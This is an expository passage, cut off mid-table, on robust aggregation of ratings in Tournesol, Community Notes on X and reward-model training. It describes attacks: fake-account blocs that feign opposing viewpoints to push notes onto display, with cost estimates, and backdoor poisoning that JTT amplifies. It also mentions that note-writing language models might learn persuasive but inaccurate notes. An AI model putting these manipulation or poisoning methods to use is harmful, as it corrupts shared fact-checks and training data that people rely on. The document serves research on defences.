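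The bloc has less power over videos that many people have rated. Suppose 100 fully trusted contributors rate a video. Most give it a score of 1, which displays as 71, and the rest give it a very low score.

| Raters who give a very low score | Global score | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 71 |
| 15 | 0.63 | 53 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 25 | −0.63 | −53 |

A bloc of ten has no effect here, because the score starts to fall only with the thirteenth low rating. A group of 20 can cancel the approval of the other 80, so Tournesol's rule gives objectors much more influence than a median would, and enthusiasts correspondingly less. If most raters gave the video −1 instead, its score would not rise at all until more than 72 of the 100 loved it.

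### Recovering what everyone agrees on

A cap could make a method safe by making it ignore everyone. Allouah and colleagues therefore also require sparse unanimity, meaning that if all voters have the same underlying preferences, the method recovers them even though each voter judges only a few alternatives and uses a different scale. Their full method, Mehestan, from which Solidago takes its rescaling, achieves this under two conditions. Any two voters must have at least one pair of alternatives in common to which each of them gives different scores. Each alternative must also have more than

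$$N_0 = \frac{8}{L} \left( \frac{\text{largest gap between two true scores}}{\text{smallest nonzero gap}} \right)^2$$

voters. Suppose four videos have true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so with L at 0.1 each video needs more than 1,280 voters. Tournesol's 190,000 comparisons, spread over 35,000 videos, come to about 11 per video. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer voters may often be enough. But for the guarantee to cover a group of ten, L would have to be above 12.8, and one voter could then move a score by more than the entire range of scores.

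Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on 150 simulated voters and 300 alternatives. In the tests with attackers, honest voters scored about 8% of the alternatives, while malicious voters scored all of them. Setting L at 0.1 made the method considerably more resistant to attackers than no cap, and reduced accuracy only slightly in tests without attackers. When votes were very sparse, a simpler median of normalised scores did better than Mehestan, because too few voters had judged the same alternatives.

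All the honest voters in these tests had the same underlying preferences, so there was no minority to protect. Allouah and colleagues suspect the guarantee can't be extended very far. They conjecture that no capped method can always recover the preferences of even a majority of active voters when the others disagree.

### What the cap costs a small honest group

Suppose ten trusted contributors watch videos on a subject that nobody else on the platform follows, and all ten think one video is superb. Together they can raise its displayed score to at most 24, while a hundred people with the same opinion could raise it to 93. The cap limits the ten just as it would limit a coordinated bloc, because both groups could submit identical reports.

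Raising L to 1 would let the ten reach 93, but a single trusted contributor could then lower any unrated video's score to −71. Hoang and colleagues found the same conflict in simulations, where a tighter cap made the scores more resilient and a looser one made them more accurate if most users were trustworthy. The simulated untrustworthy users scored videos opposite to the others' near-consensus, as a sincere dissenter might.

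The ten lose less if the platform also uses their personal models. The spring doesn't shrink their personal scores, so recommendations based on those scores could still suit them. The spring reduces the ten's influence only on decisions that everyone has to share, such as which videos to recommend to people without an account.

### People who are hard to verify

Ratings from contributors without an accepted email address still count as long as nobody attacks. If ninety fully trusted people and ten untrusted ones rate the same video, the allowance for untrusted weight is 2 + 9 = 11, which is enough to give each of the ten a full vote.

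If an attacker adds ninety fake accounts, the allowance stays at 11, but 100 untrusted accounts now share it, so each gets a weight of 0.11. The attacker gets about 10% of the total weight, whereas ninety extra tickets in the lottery would have brought nearly half. The trusted contributors keep their full votes. The combined weight of the ten honest people without trust falls from 10 to 1.1, so almost all the influence the attacker gains comes from them.

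They can gain trust through vouching, but the process is slow. Contributors have no trust unless a chain of vouches connects them to someone with an accepted address. To reach full trust directly, a person needs vouches from eight fully trusted people who vouch for nobody else, or from 19 who each vouch for ten people. That is much easier for someone whose friends work at universities than for a member of a community with few ties to such institutions.

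The discount on private ratings can also reduce the same people's influence. Hoang and colleagues allow private ratings because contributors may face retaliation, for example for promoting a video that criticises their government or employer. During the attack above, an untrusted contributor who rated privately for this reason would have less than 6% of the weight of a trusted contributor who could safely rate in public.

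## Community Notes: counting agreement between opposed raters

Unlike Tournesol, which limits how far each rater can move a score regardless of who agrees, Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, makes a rater's influence depend on who else agrees. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. A majority alone therefore can't get a note shown, but a rater who convincingly poses as a member of the opposing side can have more influence than an honest rater.

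Community Notes is far larger than Tournesol. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted its basic model to 212.9 million ratings by 1.07 million raters. Meta initially built its own version on X's open-source algorithm, according to its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025).

### A score that sets viewpoint aside

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the equation at the core of the system. It predicts the rating that rater u gives to note n, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful:

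$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The constant μ measures how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and i_u measures how much more or less generous this rater is than average. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single axis of opinion. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's score is i_n, the helpfulness that neither generosity nor viewpoint can explain, and X typically shows a note only if this score exceeds 0.40.

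The system infers each rater's position from their ratings alone. It searches for the values that best predict all the ratings together, so people who rate the same notes in the same way end up close to each other. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the resulting axis as left versus right.

Several sets of values may fit the ratings about equally well, so training adds a penalty for large values. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) report in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that this penalty is five times as heavy for μ, i_u and i_n as for the viewpoints (0.15 times the square of the value, against 0.03 times). So when viewpoint could explain a note's praise, the model attributes much of it to viewpoint.

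Suppose Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee have viewpoints of −0.5 and Eve has a viewpoint of +0.5. Let μ and everyone's generosity be 0.17, the averages that Selvam and colleagues use. If the viewpoints stay fixed and the penalties apply per rating, the model scores a note as follows:

| Ratings | Note's position, f_n | Note's score, i_n |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee: helpful | −0.69 | 0.27 |
| The same four: helpful; Eve: not helpful | −0.88 | 0.17 |
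| All five: helpful | −0.13 | 0.54 |

Four unanimous ratings from one side leave the note hidden, because the model attributes over half of the praise to the note being on the raters' own side. Eve's praise can't be explained that way, so it lifts the score over the threshold. More raters like Ann wouldn't lift it that far. In the version that X runs, the penalties don't grow with the number of ratings, so the score would rise a little as more of them joined, but only towards 0.29.

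### The ten can block a note but can't publish one

In the fixed case, suppose the ninety have viewpoints of −0.5 and the ten have viewpoints of +0.5. A note that all 100 find helpful scores 0.49. If the ten reject it, it scores 0.19, and if only the ten find it helpful, it scores 0.04. A note therefore needs support from both sides to be published.

If only four of the ten reject a note that everyone else likes, its score falls to 0.37 and it stays hidden. Each rejection by one of the ten lowers the score six times as much as a rejection by one of the ninety. The system gives the ten this outsized influence by design, but they can use it only to keep notes hidden.

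Real notes often fail in this way. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status. Once a note was visible, raters who usually agreed with its author gave it more support, while those who usually disagreed gave it more negative ratings. Counterfactual analyses suggest that the opponents' ratings contributed substantially to these losses. Some opponents may have spotted real errors, so not every loss is a misuse of the veto.

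Notes are less likely to be published on topics where opinion is more divided. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 27.2% of notes about scams, but only 7.4% of those about elections and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. Because either side can veto a note, requiring agreement can block accurate notes that one side dislikes as well as biased ones.

X has also given minority raters a reason to hide their opinions. In September 2022 it tied contributors' right to write notes to how often their ratings matched the eventual outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. The share of their ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. The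 pattern fits honest people learning to misreport to keep their right to write notes, but X made other changes at about the same time, so the comparison doesn't prove the cause.

### Minorities that are on neither side

A minority has this veto only if its disagreement with the majority falls along the divide that the model measures. Suppose 45 raters have viewpoints of −0.5, 45 have viewpoints of +0.5, and ten are at 0 because they share a concern unrelated to that divide. If the ninety find a note helpful and the ten reject it, the note scores 0.49 and X publishes it. The same 90-to-10 split gave a score of only 0.19 when the ten were the opposing side. It would take about 20 raters at 0 in every 100 to stop the note, because the model treats their objections as ordinary dissent.

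Andreou and Sirivianos found evidence of a second divide, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding it to the model reduced error on held-out ratings by 6%, while adding a third divide barely helped. To check that the second divide wasn't just a matter of topic, they excluded all notes about COVID and Ukraine and estimated raters' positions from the remaining notes. These positions helped predict ratings on the excluded notes, which supports the existence of a second divide but doesn't confirm that it reflects trust in institutions.

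They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X published 71.5% of the notes that divided raters least along the second axis and 11.7% of those that divided them most. The current model treats the most divisive notes as modestly appealing to everyone, which hides one group's strong support for them. Adding a second axis wouldn't be enough to get them published, because their scores stayed low in the two-axis model too. X would also have to decide whether to require agreement across both divides, which would let more groups block a note, or across either one, which would let more notes through.

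More axes could also make the model count agreement across the wrong differences. Selvam and colleagues warn that when people with different tastes in tone or humour like the same note, the model might start to treat this as agreement between opponents.

Most small language communities lacked raters rather than agreement. The median Greek note received 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% overall. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%. Of the ten language communities they examined, only Hindi remained below the overall rate after this adjustment.

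### A viewpoint inferred from ratings can be feigned

Community Notes infers a rater's viewpoint only from past ratings, which the rater chooses. A coordinated bloc can therefore make some of its accounts look like opponents of the others. When all these accounts rate the same note helpful, the model counts this as agreement between people who normally disagree. Selvam and colleagues call this synthetic consensus.

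In the example above, praise from ninety raters on one side gave a score of 0.27. If a bloc adds ten accounts that appear to belong to the other side, their praise raises the score to 0.49. Unlike the false clusters in max-min training, which gained power by looking like a neglected group, these accounts gain it by passing as opponents.

Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes at X, published the first rigorous analysis of this weakness in July 2026. They used the public data up to January 2025, with 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes, and ran every test offline. In a simulation, 100 false accounts acquired viewpoints spread from about −0.4 to 0.4. The researchers then took notes less than two weeks old, whose status could still change, and estimated how many added ratings would push each one over the threshold. This table gives the share of notes for which fewer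 than ten were enough:

| Notes with a score below | With viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | With viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05, the limit for "not helpful" | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13, the lowest quarter | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24, the lower half | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40, the threshold for display | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The headline result is that a bloc could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. "Lower-quality" means that the algorithm scored the note in the lower half, not that fact-checkers judged it poor. The figure assumes that the bloc's accounts can take any viewpoint found among real raters, and it falls to 7.0% with the range that the simulated accounts actually reached. Notes just under the threshold are much easier to move, but a bloc can't push notes that raters have clearly rejected over it. A bloc could also use the same method to bring down notes already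 on display.

Honest raters may be too few to stop this. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports simulations in which bad raters making up 5–20% of the total could completely degrade the algorithm, depending on how polarised the other raters were.

### When a negative rating raises the score

The model in effect fits a straight line through the ratings, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis, and the score is the line's height at viewpoint 0. If all the raters are on one side, the line must extend beyond the data to reach 0, and one unusual rating can tilt it.

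Praise from Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee gave the note a score of 0.27. If Finn, who has a viewpoint of −1, then rates the note as not helpful, its score jumps to 0.60. Praise from Finn would have raised it only to 0.34. The negative rating raises the score more because the note appears to lose appeal towards Finn's extreme, so the model estimates that it gains appeal in the other direction. Selvam and colleagues prove that this reversal can happen only when the existing raters are tightly clustered on one side and the new rater is further out on the same side.

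X has a separate rule that would stop this example. A note needs at least four helpful ratings from each side of the axis, and nobody on Eve's side has rated this note. The flaw still matters to anyone who reuses the equation without that rule.

### What X added

The rule requiring raters from each side doesn't stop synthetic consensus, because a bloc that feigns opposing viewpoints supplies both sides. X also checks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. These safeguards become more effective as a bloc reuses its accounts, so they limit a long campaign more than a single attack.

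As a result of the study, X also introduced population sample filtering. Some contributors seek out the notes they rate, while others rate notes because X asked them to. X now recalculates a note's score using only the ratings it requested, and withholds helpful status if the two scores differ too much. A bloc can't choose which raters X will ask. Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note would cost about $30 without this filter, almost all of it for maintaining accounts. If X sampled 1% of raters, the bloc would need about a hundred times as many accounts.

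Their estimates cover only the core equation, so the other safeguards should make real attacks harder. Once a falsely promoted note appears, new ratings from honest people may also bring it back down. But the researchers searched for the best added ratings one at a time, and a better search might find attacks that need fewer ratings.

### Giving more weight to raters who recognise quality

Once the standard model has allowed for viewpoint, every rater counts equally towards a note's score. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, replace i_n in the equation with ρ_u i_n, where ρ_u measures how strongly rater u's ratings respond to quality. If d_un is what remains of a rating after subtracting μ, the rater's generosity and the viewpoint term, the new score is roughly

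$$i_n = \frac{\sum_u \rho_u \, d_{un}}{\sum_u \rho_u^2 + \lambda}$$

where λ is a penalty that pulls scores towards zero. Setting every ρ_u to 1 gives the standard model. The method learns ρ_u from the rater's whole history, so someone who votes at random or purely by party gradually loses influence. The adjustment is moderate. In data from the six months before the 2024 US election, the median rater kept a weight of about 1, while the lowest 1% had 0.48 or less.

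The new model needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy on heavily rated notes. Accuracy here means how close a model's score was to its own later score, based on more ratings, so a model that quickly reached a stable but wrong score would also do well. Goyal and colleagues therefore ran a simulation in which they knew each note's true quality. When half the raters were bad, the new model's error was 0.20, compared with 0.32 for the standard model.

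Goyal and colleagues simulated coordinated attacks by 100 groups of 10 to 80 raters, with each group trying to suppress well-rated notes from the other side. The scores of the targeted notes moved 8% to 39% less than under the standard model, measured by squared distance. Most of the damage remained, partly because the attackers had earned their weights through genuine earlier ratings. Goyal and colleagues say the method isn't strategyproof, and that any reputation score gives people a reason to manipulate it.

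Researchers disagree about how to judge a rater's reliability. Alimohammadi and colleagues would give more weight to raters whose behaviour the model predicts well, so that consistent dissenters keep their influence. Goyal and colleagues tried similar weights and found that they favoured people with extreme viewpoints, because strict partisans are easy to predict. But their own measure can disadvantage minorities outside the main divide. If ten people consistently judge notes by a concern that divide doesn't capture, their ratings may look unresponsive to quality, and the method would then reduce their weight.

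### Training language models on community ratings

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed using these ratings to train language models to write notes, a method they called reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of raters would judge a draft, and the score i_n calculated from those predictions would be the reward. They warned that a model might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, or settle on a bland style that offends nobody. As a partial remedy, they suggested also rewarding notes that are new in style or approach.

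X has since given a version of its Grok model extra training to write notes, based on what people had previously found helpful. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) calls this model CN Grok and describes a second customised model that predicts whether a draft will earn helpful status and filters out weak ones. The system combined both models with an ordinary version of Grok, and in June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes that X displayed, though human raters still decide which notes appear. The paper doesn't specify CN Grok's reward, so it is unclear whether training used the cross-camp score that Li and colleagues proposed or a simpler signal.

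Two related projects use feedback differently. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes X's Collaborative Notes, which revises an AI draft in response to ratings and suggestions without retraining the model. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training on citation counts, which does not test for agreement between opposed groups.

### From notes to reward models

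The rating equation adapts easily to pairwise comparisons. If raters judge responses A and B under the Bradley-Terry model, μ and the rater's generosity cancel out, leaving

$$P_u(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left[\, i_A - i_B + f_u (f_A - f_B) \,\right]}}$$

A developer could fit this model and train the policy on the shared score i alone. Suppose the ninety prefer A by 1, the ten prefer B by 1, and their viewpoints are −0.5 and +0.5. Viewpoint then explains the whole disagreement, so A and B get the same shared score. The policy would produce them in the same proportions as the original model did, however many raters were on each side. If both groups liked a third response D almost as much as their favourites, D would get a higher shared score, and a policy with a small β would nearly always produce it.

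This favours compromise. A veto on X can leave a post without a note, but a chatbot has to say something, even if it only declines to answer. When no response pleases both sides, the shared score gives the policy little guidance, so the policy mostly keeps the original model's behaviour. Scores learned from comparisons also have no fixed zero, so the 0.40 threshold has no direct equivalent.

Feigning a viewpoint would work just as well against this reward model, because it would also infer f_u from a rater's own labels. The damage could last longer, since X can withdraw a bad note when new ratings arrive, but a developer would have to retrain a policy that had learned from false agreement. Unlike X, developers can assign comparisons to raters at random from the start, which stops a bloc from concentrating on its chosen targets. They would also need many raters to judge overlapping sets of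 responses, since a viewpoint estimated from a handful of labels is mostly noise.

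## Telling an honest minority from poisoned data

The methods so far mostly limit the influence of a rater's labels, whether or not the rater is honest. A developer could instead try to find and delete dishonest labels, but these usually stand out because they are unusual, and so do honest labels from people with unusual opinions.

In *Like Oil and Water* (2025), Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues tested this conflict directly by applying methods that amplify minorities and methods that remove poison to the same data. They used image classifiers, not reward models, and their minorities were rare kinds of picture, not people, so the numbers may not carry over to preference data. But the methods select examples by how a model learns from them, and a developer could select raters' choices the same way.

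### Rare pictures and planted ones

One dataset, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training pictures of landbirds and waterbirds. Most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water, so a classifier can do well using only the background. Such a classifier fails on waterbirds shown on land, which make up 1.2% of the data. The other dataset, CelebA, has 162,770 photographs of faces, which the classifier sorts into blond and not blond. Blond men make up 0.9% of the data.

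The researchers tested two methods that try to help such groups without being told which pictures belong to them:

- Just Train Twice (JTT) first trains a deliberately limited model and collects the training pictures it gets wrong. It then trains a second model on data in which each of these pictures appears many times, 100 times for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA.
- GEORGE trains an ordinary model, clusters the pictures by how the model represents them internally, and trains again to reduce the loss of the worst-off cluster. Ramesh and colleagues adapted the same worst-group technique to preference data.

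The researchers then poisoned 1% or 2% of the training set. In the main attack, a backdoor, they pasted a small white square into some pictures and gave them the wrong label, so that the trained model would misclassify any picture with the square. This table shows the share of each kind of picture that the methods selected for amplification:

| | JTT, Waterbirds | JTT, CelebA | GEORGE, Waterbirds |
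|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pictures | 98.5% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| Smallest minority | 94.6% | 96.7% | 93.4% |
| Majority groups | 5.0% | 9.8% | 12.5% |

In every attack in this test, the methods selected 98% to 100% of the poisoned data, always a larger share than they selected of the smallest minority. They found the minority as intended but couldn't separate it from the poisoned data.

### How amplification turns a failed attack into a successful one

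To measure the damage, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared each method with a version in which they removed the poison from the amplified set by hand, leaving only the original quantity in the training data. On CelebA, the backdoor worked 0.3% of the time in that version and 97.7% of the time when JTT ran normally. The effect was smaller on Waterbirds, where success rose from 0.5% to 20.4% with JTT and from 0.4% to 15.8% with GEORGE. For a third attack, which targeted five particular pictures in each of three runs, success rose from 13.3% to 20%, a difference of one picture.

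Another attack mislabelled pictures in order to ruin the model's accuracy on one chosen group. On CelebA, it shows what happens to the minority as the poison increases:

| Poison in the training data | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost by the targeted group, ordinary training | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Accuracy lost by the targeted group, JTT | 0.1% | 6.3% | 14.1% | 46.8% |
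| Accuracy on the worst-off group, ordinary training | 43.3% | 41.1% | 45.0% | 45.6% |
| Accuracy on the worst-off group, JTT | 81.7% | 83.3% | 77.9% | 48.2% |

With up to 1% of the data poisoned, JTT still helped the worst-off group a great deal. At 2%, that benefit had almost disappeared, and accuracy on the targeted group had fallen by nearly half. The attack barely affected ordinary training, which performed poorly on the worst-off group even without poisoning.

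### What the impossibility result assumes

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, selecting examples by their loss can't separate minority examples from poisoned ones. They consider two classes and one misleading feature, such as the background. The attacker takes pictures from an honest group and reverses their labels. If the model gives a picture's correct label a probability of 95%, it gives the reversed label 5%. Reversing the labels of the pictures with the lowest loss therefore creates the examples with the highest loss.

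The proof is meant to show that the model gives the labels of poisoned data a lower average probability than the labels of any honest group. It assumes that the true labels of the easiest group get a higher average probability than the false labels of poison made from any group. The researchers justify this assumption by noting that a realistic attacker can add only a little poison. But the probabilities of a picture's two possible labels add up to 1, so the assumption is the same inequality as the conclusion, written differently.

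To extend this from averages to individual pictures, they assume that the probabilities for the two kinds of picture are independent and have the same standard deviation σ. If the averages are μ_c for the minority and μ_p for the poison, a poisoned picture has a higher loss than a minority picture with probability above 1 − ε whenever

$$\sigma \leq \sqrt{\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}} - 1} \cdot \frac{\mu_c - \mu_p}{2}$$

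This condition is demanding. With averages of 30% for the minority and 5% for the poison, a 90% guarantee requires a standard deviation of at most 2.9 percentage points, and probabilities for individual pictures are likely to vary far more than that. But the proof uses a worst-case inequality, so the poison may often be harder even when the condition fails.

The result applies to methods that amplify everything above a certain loss. If poison were reliably harder than the minority, a developer could add a second cut-off to exclude the hardest examples. An attacker could respond by starting from somewhat harder pictures. On CelebA, the backdoor succeeded 97.7% of the time with pictures of non-blond men, the easiest group, and 91.2% of the time with blond women, whose average loss was about 11 times as high. It failed only with blond men, the hardest group.

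### What poisoning defences do to the minority

The opposite approach is to remove outliers. During training, EPIc, a defence from 2022, repeatedly drops examples that would move the model in a direction shared by few others. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that it removed nearly all the poison, but also removed examples from the smallest minority at a similar rate.

On a tenth of CelebA, accuracy on the worst-off group was 40.5% with EPIc and 54.8% with a version that was prevented from removing minority pictures. Both versions stopped the backdoor. Overall accuracy was about 94% in both cases, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the difference for the worst-off group.

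That is the largest loss they report for EPIc, and it shrank as the dataset grew:

| Share of CelebA used | Worst-off group, minority protected from removal | Worst-off group, EPIc unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.8% | 40.5% |
| 20% | 52.3% | 43.1% |
| 50% | 50.3% | 46.4% |
| 100% | 45.9% | 43.6% |

The last difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The trend may occur because a minority picture is less isolated when the data contain more pictures like it. If so, collecting more labels from a small group of raters might protect that group from this kind of filter, though a bloc could protect itself in the same way.

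Defences that never delete an example had a similar effect. In a simulation of federated training with 100 users, the server took the median instead of the average of the users' updates to each parameter. Accuracy on the worst-off group fell by 23.7 percentage points, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues then tried combining the two approaches on Waterbirds, using EPIc to list suspicious pictures and stopping JTT from amplifying anything on the list. A short EPIc run missed enough poison for the attack to work, while a longer run listed most of the minority pictures too. Reducing the attack's success rate to below 1% lowered accuracy on the worst-off group by over 35 percentage points. With a perfect list of the poison, the model achieved over 80% accuracy on that group and the attack's success rate stayed below 1%. Protecting the minority and blocking the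 attack are therefore compatible if the developer knows which examples are poisoned.

### Filtering raters by consistency or attentiveness

False preferences are harder to recognise than false image labels. Anyone can correct a mislabelled photograph of a bird by looking at it, but a preference label has no such check. However, each rater usually supplies many labels, so a developer can judge the rater's whole record instead of one label at a time.

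One possible test is whether a rater's judgments are consistent. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the more consistent half of the raters judged prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did, so the filter makes the labels stricter. The raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the difference in consistency, so there is no evidence that the filter removes a particular social group. It is not yet known whether the filter leads to a better reward model.

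The rating scale may explain part of the pattern. The researchers counted two ratings of similar prompts as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, so a rater who scores everything above 90 can never be counted as inconsistent. If 10 out of 100 raters exaggerated by scoring every prompt 100, they would also pass the filter. If the filter then removed the less consistent half of the raters, the exaggerators' share would double from 10% to 20%.

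*Users as Annotators* proposes a filter for attentiveness. The developer shows users one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and assumes that a user picks the stronger model's response with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here μ is the rate at which people in general prefer the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, which ranges from 0 (picks at random) to 1 (chooses carefully). An algorithm estimates η from the user's past choices, and the developer keeps only the labels of attentive users.

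If μ is 70%, a careful user who likes the weaker model's shorter answers might pick the stronger model only half the time. The formula then gives them an attentiveness of 0, the same as someone tossing a coin. But a liar who always picks the stronger model in 90 ordinary comparisons and lies in ten that matter to them will pick it at least 90% of the time and appear fully attentive.

The filter assumes μ is the same for every user. The paper suggests estimating it from a few dozen comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts, whose tastes then become the standard. It also suggests clustering users when their averages differ, which would give a minority its own standard. But a bloc could form a false cluster, as it could under max-min training.

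### People with unpopular opinions are harder to predict

A developer might also distrust raters whose choices a model can't predict. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) measured which raters this would affect. Perspectivist models predict each person's ratings separately instead of predicting one correct answer. The researchers trained 15 of these algorithms on 46 datasets of ratings of English texts, and scored each rater by how often others rated the same text differently.

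The more an annotator disagreed with others, the worse the algorithms predicted their ratings. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement raised the mean squared error by 2.5% of the square of the rating scale's range. On a scale from 0 to 100, a typical error of 25 points would grow to about 30. The number of texts an annotator had rated made no significant difference. This suggests that more labels from a dissenter may not close the accuracy gap, which is a problem for methods that fit a reward model to each rater.

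The study is correlational, and careless annotators also disagree with others and are hard to predict. Lowmanstone and colleagues relied on the dataset creators to exclude invalid ratings, so some of the extra error may come from carelessness rather than unpopular opinions. A developer who used prediction error to find bad raters would face the same ambiguity.

### Weighting raters by their track record

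Instead of removing raters, a developer can gradually reduce the weight of those who turn out to be wrong. Hao and Duan describe such a scheme in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024). In each round, every rater reports a probability that response A is better than response B, and the developer trains the model on the weighted average. After releasing the model, the developer observes which response customers actually prefer. Rater i's weight then changes to

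$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t \left( 1 - \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left( \hat{p}_{ij} - c_j \right)^2 \right)$$

where m is the number of prompts in the round, p̂_ij is the rater's reported probability for prompt j, and c_j is 1 if customers preferred A and 0 if they preferred B. The number α sets how fast weights fall.

A rater who expects customers to prefer A with probability q minimises their expected penalty by reporting q. Hao and Duan prove that honesty therefore maximises the rater's total weight over time. They also prove that the developer eventually does about as well as if it had always followed the most accurate rater.

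The proof of honesty assumes that raters expect customers to share their own preferences, and a rater who belongs to a minority may know that this is false. In the fixed case, suppose the ninety report 100% for A, the ten report 0%, and customers prefer A 90% of the time. The average penalty is 0.1 for the ninety and 0.9 for the ten. With the paper's formula for α and a plan of 100 rounds, the combined weight of the ten changes as follows:

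| | At the start | After 20 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten disagree on every prompt | 10% | 0.3% | almost 0% |
| The ten disagree on one prompt in ten | 10% | 7.4% | 2.1% |

(The second row assumes that everyone, including customers, agrees on the other prompts.) An honest dissenter therefore looks inaccurate, even when they disagree on only a few topics. The ten could keep their weight by reporting 90% for A, which accurately forecasts what customers want, but then the data would no longer contain their own preference.

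The result depends on which customers the developer observes. If people who use screen readers judged the answers to their own questions, raters who share their needs would look accurate. The same raters would look wrong if the developer averaged over all customers.

The scheme also does little to stop occasional lies. With 50 prompts per round, an otherwise accurate rater who gives one completely false answer loses about 0.4% of their weight. A lie in the final round carries no penalty, because no later round uses the weight. The guarantee covers raters who want as much weight as possible, but a strategic rater wants a particular policy and may be willing to give up weight to get it.

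In their 2026 paper on crowdsourcing, Hao and Duan apply the same formula to questions with a factual answer, such as whether a road is congested. Sensors in the road later reveal the answer. If this check is wrong with probability at most ε, a rater's best report differs from their true belief by at most ε. In one experiment, they used reports from several radio receivers to train GPT-2 to recognise whether a channel was busy. In such a task, a receiver whose report differs from the truth is wrong, so reducing its weight doesn't suppress anyone's preferences.

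Hao and Duan note that ordinary crowdsourcing has no such check. A common substitute is to estimate the true answers from the raters' own reports, then score each rater against those estimates. Hao and Duan prove that this isn't strategyproof, because raters can appear reliable by siding with the majority. The method also measures accuracy by agreement with the majority. If ninety raters choose A and ten choose B, the estimated answer is A and the ten are automatically counted as wrong.

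### Worst-case training with contaminated data

Some recent methods try to protect against uneven performance and false data at the same time. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas took a theoretical approach in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025). Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the worst case among all datasets that are close to the real one:

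$$\min_{w} \; \max_{Q \,:\, W(P, Q) \leq \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[ \ell(w; x) \right]$$

P is the distribution of honest data, ℓ is the loss of a model with weights w, and the distance W measures how far the data must be moved to turn P into Q. The developer never sees P, because an attacker has replaced a share ε of the training examples with examples of their choosing.

Li and colleagues give an efficient algorithm whose error grows only in proportion to √ε. It works for models that are linear in a fixed set of features and have a suitable loss, including Bradley-Terry reward models with fixed features. To separate honest data from poison, it relies on the assumption that the honest examples have bounded covariance, meaning that they don't vary too much in any direction. A large group of examples far from the rest would break this limit, so the algorithm can treat it as suspicious.

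A moderately different minority stays within the variance limit but may still have no influence. Suppose ten of 100 honest examples lie at a distance d from the other ninety. They add 0.09d² to the variance, so with a limit of 1, d can be at most about 3.3. Including the ten then moves the overall average by at most about 0.33. If the developer allows for 10% poison, the guaranteed error bound is proportional to √0.1, or about 0.32. An algorithm could therefore ignore the ten completely and still roughly meet that bound.

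The method also avoids much of the conflict because the worst case it prepares for is a small shift in the data. For the models it covers, this amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on large parameters, which gives no extra weight to the examples the model fits worst. Li and colleagues point out that some other worst-case objectives do give extreme examples more weight and so can amplify outliers. Those objectives are closer to what JTT and max-min training do for a minority.

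### FairMean caps the extra weight

Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *FairMean*, don't try to recognise attackers at all. They study federated training, whose participants they call clients. A client with loss z gets the weight

$$a(z) = 1 + \kappa \, \frac{z}{z + \tau}$$

so clients that the model serves badly count for more, but never for more than 1 + κ. The number τ is the loss at which a client gets half of the possible extra weight.

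They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, with ten clients, two of which had false labels. The table shows accuracy for the worst-off honest client:

| Method | No attack | Random false labels | Each class swapped with another |
|---|---|---|---|
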